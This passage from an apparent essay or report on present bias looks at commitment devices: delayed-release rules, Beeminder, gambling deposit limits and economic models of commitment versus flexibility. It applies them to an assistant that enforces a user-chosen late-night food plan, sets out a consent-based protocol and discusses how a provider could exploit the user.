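| US law on recurring charges | In force | Not covered | A simple way to cancel |

No rule already in force for adults deals specifically with an assistant that waits for a vulnerable moment to suggest a commitment. Cancellation rights help afterwards, but only if the user notices the problem and acts in time. They also make it harder for sophisticated users to buy a binding commitment. If Alice must be able to end any paid plan with one click, a company can hardly sell her one that will still bind her at midnight.

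## Commitment rules that leave the user a way out

If Alice's request to cancel her plan takes effect only the next day, she keeps the right to cancel but can't use it to get tonight's burger. Unlike the threshold rule, this delay doesn't require the assistant to estimate how likely a lapse is, because asking to cancel no longer gets her anything tonight.

### The delay rule

In the exercise example, a session takes 6 units of effort and brings 8 units of later benefit, and β is 0.5. Suppose the user faces a fine for missing a daily session, too large to be worth paying, and can leave the arrangement only by asking a day ahead. Today's session is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 to them, so they would like to skip it, but asking now would release them only from tomorrow's session onward. Tomorrow's session is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1 to them, so they do not ask.

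If the benefit has really fallen to 4, tomorrow's session is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 4) = −1, so the user asks to be released from the commitment. They still go today, for the last time, and lose 2 units on that session.

When the user decides whether to ask, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so β shrinks both equally. The user therefore asks only if the effort exceeds the benefit, whatever the value of β. This matches the long-run criterion, but here the user applies it without anyone measuring their bias. Over ten sessions, the rule does almost as well as the better of the two alternatives in each case.

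| Rule | Total if the benefit is still 8 | Total if the benefit has fallen to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0, because the user skips every session | 0 |
| No release | +20 | −20 |
| Release after a day | +20 | −2 |

Laibson used a similar delay in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. People in that model can put savings into an asset that they must start selling one period before the money arrives, and borrowing against it takes just as long. Laibson also explained that a contract forcing them to save would not bind them, because tomorrow's self would renegotiate it and American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty when the other party has lost nothing. Alice and her assistant could renegotiate in the same way at midnight, so a request to shorten the delay has to wait as long as a request to end the plan.

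### Where a delay fails

Some cravings outlast the delay. In *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, an interview study, one gambler described waiting out a three-week minimum period and then raising the limit again. Very short waits may do even less. In *'Out of sight, out of mind'*, which reports on German focus groups, one participant dismissed a compulsory five-minute break after an hour's play, saying people just go to the toilet or get something to eat. Other participants valued a 24-hour ban as an "emergency brake".

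One day is also too short if preferences reverse more than a day before the smaller reward is due, as they do under hyperbolic discounting. In the earlier example with k = 1, a person chooses between 100 on day 10 and 150 on day 12. The two rewards are worth the same on day 7, and after that the person prefers the smaller one. On day 9, the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger 37.5, so someone bound to wait would already ask for a release that takes effect the next day. The delay would have to be longer than three days to make the person ask while they still prefer to wait.

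Naive users are a problem at any length. Someone who expects to go to the gym even without a commitment sees no harm in being released from it. They may ask for release because the arrangement annoys them, and then stay at home when the day comes.

Emergencies need an exception, since Alice cannot wait a day if her blood sugar is low. A delay also amounts to a refusal when the opportunity will be gone by the next day, as when old friends are in town for one night.

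### Beeminder and gambling limits

Since at least 2011, the goal-tracking service Beeminder, on which users put money at stake, has made users wait before they can make a goal easier. According to its *What is the akrasia horizon?* ("akrasia" means acting against one's own better judgement), such a change takes at least seven days to take effect. The wait covers breaks, quitting and lowering the amount at stake, but not some other settings, such as the time of day by which the user must finish.

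Beeminder points out that users who have done enough in advance to have a week's buffer can stop work as soon as they ask to quit, because the change will take effect before the buffer runs out.

Little scientific evidence supports the choice of a week. Beeminder cites a study in which people who ordered groceries online for the next day bought more ice cream and fewer vegetables than people who ordered for the following week. It also says it relied on "raw guesswork" and years of experience with users. It offers no controlled test of whether seven days works better than two or twenty.

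Under the *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* from Britain's Gambling Commission, in the version that applies from September 30, 2026, customers can cap their deposits over a day, a week or a month. A lower limit takes effect immediately, but a higher one takes effect only if the customer confirms the request after waiting at least 24 hours. Gambling companies must also prompt active customers at least every six months to review their accounts.

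The asymmetry makes sense because someone who sets a limit too low can raise it the next day, but someone who raises it during a losing streak may lose a month's wages that night. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gambling support via financial services firms explore phase 1* (2024) similarly recommends that banks make tools such as blocks on gambling payments easier to reach and slower to switch off.

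Present bias affects the decision again at the final confirmation, though, because the wait is over by then and confirming frees the customer at once. The confirmation screens out requests that people have forgotten or regretted, but someone who is tempted at the same hour the next day will confirm. It would work better at a time when the customer does not usually gamble.

### Whether the limits work

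Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, studied 4,328 people in Finland who had just joined a gambling site and mainly played online slots. Everyone could set a deposit limit, which they could lower at once but raise or remove only after seven days. The site prompted some users, chosen at random, to set one. Among those who saw the prompt during registration, 45 per cent set a limit, compared with 6.5 per cent of those without a prompt. Yet the prompted groups lost as much money over 90 days as the control group.

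The customers who most needed a limit may have avoided being held to one. They could choose any amount, and depending on the group, 29 to 41 per cent of those who set a limit later raised or removed it. These customers lost more than those who left their limits alone. Many other customers had little need for a limit, since about a quarter of the sample never gambled on the site again after their first day. The experiment tested the prompt but not the seven-day wait, which applied to every group.

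Other researchers are more positive about limit-setting. Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, found that customers who set limits reduced their bets and losses compared with customers who did not. But these customers chose to set limits, so the comparison may overstate the benefit. Heirene and Wohl (2025), in *Setting limits on expectations*, call the evidence for limits robust but report that only 1 to 17 per cent of gamblers typically use such tools.

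Riley, Oakes and Lawn's (2024) review of 55 studies, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, reports more mixed results. One randomised trial in the review tested a ban closer to a pure delay. Online gamblers excluded themselves for seven days and could not shorten the ban. Their cravings and mistaken beliefs about gambling lessened, but their gambling habits did not change in the short term.

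The Phone Dashboard experiment by Allcott and colleagues provides better support, since limits that users could rarely lift the same day did reduce their phone use. But those users had help choosing their limits, whereas many of the gamblers had only a single prompt.

### A minimum rule for needs that pass

A delay suits lasting changes, because one more unwanted session matters little if Alice is then free of all the later ones. It does not help when she has a good reason to break the plan for one night. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out how much freedom a present-biased person should keep for such cases.

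In their model, a person divides a sum of money between spending now, c, and saving, k. Just before choosing, they learn how much they need to spend this time. This need is θ, and nobody else can observe it. When the moment comes, they choose the division that maximises

θU(c) + βW(k)

where U and W are the satisfaction they get from spending and from saving. Beforehand, they would have wanted to maximise θU(c) + W(k), without the β. They cannot arrange in advance to spend more when θ is high, because they could always claim that it was. They can only rule some choices out.

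Amador and colleagues show that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. A biased person with need θ spends as much as an unbiased person with need θ/β would. If β is 0.75, someone with a need of 1 spends like an unbiased person with a need of 1.33, which might be a real need. But if needs never exceed 1.5, a biased person with a need above 1.125 wants to spend more than any real need could justify, so the planner gains nothing by allowing that much spending.

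The best limit is stricter than this, because many people who want to spend slightly less are also exaggerating. It starts to bind at the need θₚ for which θₚ/β equals the average of all needs from θₚ upwards. Suppose a person has $100, their need is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the amount. If β is 0.75, then θₚ is 0.9, because 0.9/0.75 is 1.2, which is also the average of needs between 0.9 and 1.5.

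| β | Minimum saving | How often the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $42 | 27% of the time |
| 0.75 | $45 | 60% of the time |
| 0.5 | $50 | Always |

A person with mild bias mostly decides for themselves, but at 0.5 the bias is so strong that they do best with a fixed amount and no freedom to choose.

The best arrangement consists only of a minimum with complete freedom above it if and only if (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) keeps rising as θ increases to θₚ. Here f(θ) is the likelihood of a need of θ, and F(θ) is the probability of a smaller one. The condition holds whenever larger needs are at least as likely as smaller ones, and for nearly any pattern of needs if the bias is mild. It can fail if the likelihood drops steeply at some point, and the planner would then do better to forbid some choices in the middle of the range too. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov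 (2013) corrected part of the original analysis by showing that the best arrangement sometimes also makes the person throw money away, even when their need is greatest.

For Alice, the equivalent of a minimum is a rule that she goes without a late order on at least five evenings a week. She can order late on the other two without explaining why. That leaves room for evenings with friends and birthdays, although present bias may lead her to use up both evenings early in the week.

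In the model, if an outsider can verify a need, the planner can write it into the agreement, and commitment no longer conflicts with flexibility. A glucose reading might verify a medical need in this way, but an outsider can't verify a user's statement that they've had a terrible day.

In the model, each need is unrelated to the last, so it does not cover lasting changes of values. Halac and Yared have studied a version with persistent needs, in which a government is biased towards spending. Alice can combine the two simpler rules, using an allowance for passing needs and a delayed release for lasting changes.

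### Why deleting an option can help

Removing a choice can also help someone finish a long project. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren represent a project as a graph, in which each link is a task that takes some effort and the person chooses a route to the end. *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a PhD student with a β of 1/3 and three possible routes to a degree.

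| Route | Costs of the tasks, in order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 12 |
| Shortcut | 6, 1, 6 | 13 |
| Detour | 6, 1, 3, 7 | 17 |

The degree is worth 24, which feels like 8 until the student gets it. At each stage, the student counts the work in the next task in full and the work in later tasks at a third, and gives up if the total exceeds 8. At the start, the steady route feels like 6 + 6/3 = 8, which is just acceptable. After the first task, the rest of the steady route feels like 3.33 and the shortcut feels like 3, so the student switches. One task later, finishing the shortcut feels like 6 and the detour feels like 3 + 7/3 = 5.33, so the student takes the detour and does 17 units of work instead of 12.

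If the detour's last task cost 8.5 instead of 7, the student would still take the detour but give up before the last task. Deleting the task that costs 1 removes both the shortcut and the detour, so the student finishes the steady route.

Deleting too many options can keep the user from starting. In the example, the student's supervisor mainly wants the last task of the shortcut done. If the supervisor leaves only that route, the effort feels like 6 + 7/3 = 8.33 and the student never begins. Deleting only the first task of the detour works. The student starts out expecting to take the steady route, then switches to the shortcut and completes it with a total effort of 13. This suits the supervisor, but the student would have done better with the steady route. An assistant can delete options to benefit its user or its provider, and the user may finish the task either way.

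Belova and colleagues prove that there is unlikely to be an efficient method for finding even a small set of deletions in every project. Their student is naive, but *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) shows that deletion can help sophisticated people too. When they are collecting rewards, removing a small share of the options can greatly improve their worst results.

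### Four responses in order of strength

When Alice asks for a burger, the assistant can remind her of the plan, ask for her reason, delay placing the order or ending the plan, or decline to help. Under each of the four views about whom the assistant should serve, a different set of these responses is acceptable.

| Response | Follow the current request | Hold her to the plan | Serve long-term well-being | Weigh all her selves |
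|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | Yes, once | Yes, but too weak alone | Yes | Yes |
| Ask for a reason | Yes, if she need not answer | Yes | Yes, as it may reveal a mistake | Yes, as it may reveal a change of values |
| Delay | Only briefly | Yes, if it outlasts the craving | Yes, if waiting does little harm | Yes, if her other selves gain more than she loses tonight |
| Decline with no release date | No | Yes, if she asked for it and her values have not changed | Only to prevent serious harm | Rarely, as it silences later selves |

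A one-day delay before the plan ends is stronger than it sounds, because the assistant still declines tonight's order. But unlike with an outright refusal, Alice knows when the refusals will stop if she still wants them to.

Declining does little if Alice can open another app, because the assistant has deleted only one of several links to the burger in the graph. Gamblers who reach a limit may also have other places to go. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* examined a Swedish deposit limit that applied at each operator separately, and many of the people it restricted went on to gamble elsewhere. In Norway, very few customers of the state operator gambled elsewhere after reaching a limit that covered all its games, according to a survey cited in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*.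 Heirene and Wohl put the share who did so at 16 to 18 per cent among higher-risk players.

Alice could make her commitment harder to get around by asking the assistant to set limits in her other food apps. But the assistant should not do this without being asked, because those apps leave her another way to order food if it has misunderstood her or makes a mistake.

### A protocol for Alice

Alice and her assistant could agree on the following terms one afternoon.

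| Term | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Wording | Alice describes the plan in her own words and names the foods it covers, such as burgers and pizza. If a food is not on the list, she decides. |
| Scope | The plan covers only orders that she places through the assistant after 10 p.m. She may make two such orders a week without giving a reason. |
| Start | The assistant only reminds her until she confirms the plan the next afternoon. The same applies if she makes it stricter. |
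| Expiry | The plan ends after 30 days unless she renews it. |
| Medical exceptions | If she mentions low blood sugar, medication or feeling faint, the plan does not apply, and she does not have to prove anything. |
| Delay | If she asks to loosen or end the plan, the assistant asks her to confirm the next afternoon. If she does, the change takes effect at 6 p.m. that day. |
| Exit | She can cancel payments, delete her data or leave the service at any time, with no delay. |
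| Record | She can see every rule, request and refusal, and correct any mistakes. |

The delayed start differs from the British gambling rule, under which tighter limits take effect immediately. The delay suits Alice because one more burger does her little harm, whereas a strict plan she makes in shame the morning after eating one might trouble her for a month. Beeminder also delayed both stricter and looser changes when it introduced its rule in 2011.

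Suppose she has used both of her late orders by Thursday and asks for another at midnight. The assistant tells her she has none left for the week, offers a meal that is not on her list, and explains how to end the plan, without lecturing or arguing. If present bias caused her request, tomorrow's burger is still worth −0.5 to her, so she keeps the plan.

If her doctor has told her that she no longer needs the diet, only the burger's 2 units of pleasure count, so tomorrow's burger is worth 0.5 × 2 = +1. She asks to end the plan, confirms on Friday afternoon and is free that evening, having missed at most one burger. The delay is the same whatever reason she gives, so she would gain nothing by lying about the doctor, and the assistant never has to decide whether to believe her.

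The medical exception is different because it applies as soon as she claims it. If she lies, she only gets one burger, but wrongly refusing her could be dangerous. If her blood sugar is low, a delivery may arrive too late, so the assistant should first tell her to eat something sugary she has at home and to get help if she does not improve.

If she keeps confirming and then regretting it, the delay may be too short, and she can lengthen it to several days at the next renewal. If she only wants coaching, she can set the plan to send only reminders.

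#### Paternalism

The assistant enforces a list that Alice wrote and confirmed on two separate days, and gives her the benefit of the doubt about anything else. But after she asks at midnight to end the plan, it refuses her for up to 18 hours. She is competent, so a soft paternalist could not justify this by calling her choice involuntary. The justification is that she agreed to this wait for this situation, that it is short, and that she can order elsewhere. Someone who thinks her latest request always withdraws her consent will still object, and could accept the protocol only if reminders and a brief pause replaced the overnight wait.

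#### Exploitation

A provider could use the same terms to profit from either of her selves. If it earns commission on orders, it may be tempted to remind her every week that she has two late orders left. If it sells subscriptions, it may prefer strict plans that make the service seem valuable. The assistant should therefore never advertise the unused orders, charge for stricter plans, keep money she forfeits, or suggest a new plan on the morning after a late order.

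The delay is the easiest part to abuse. A company could make customers wait a week to cancel a subscription and call it protection against impulsive decisions. Under Alice's terms, the delay applies only to restraints on her own orders, and she can end a payment immediately. If the record shows that the assistant refuses orders from restaurants that pay no commission but makes exceptions for those that do, she has evidence that it is serving the provider. She would need an outside auditor to find out whether it treats other users the same way.
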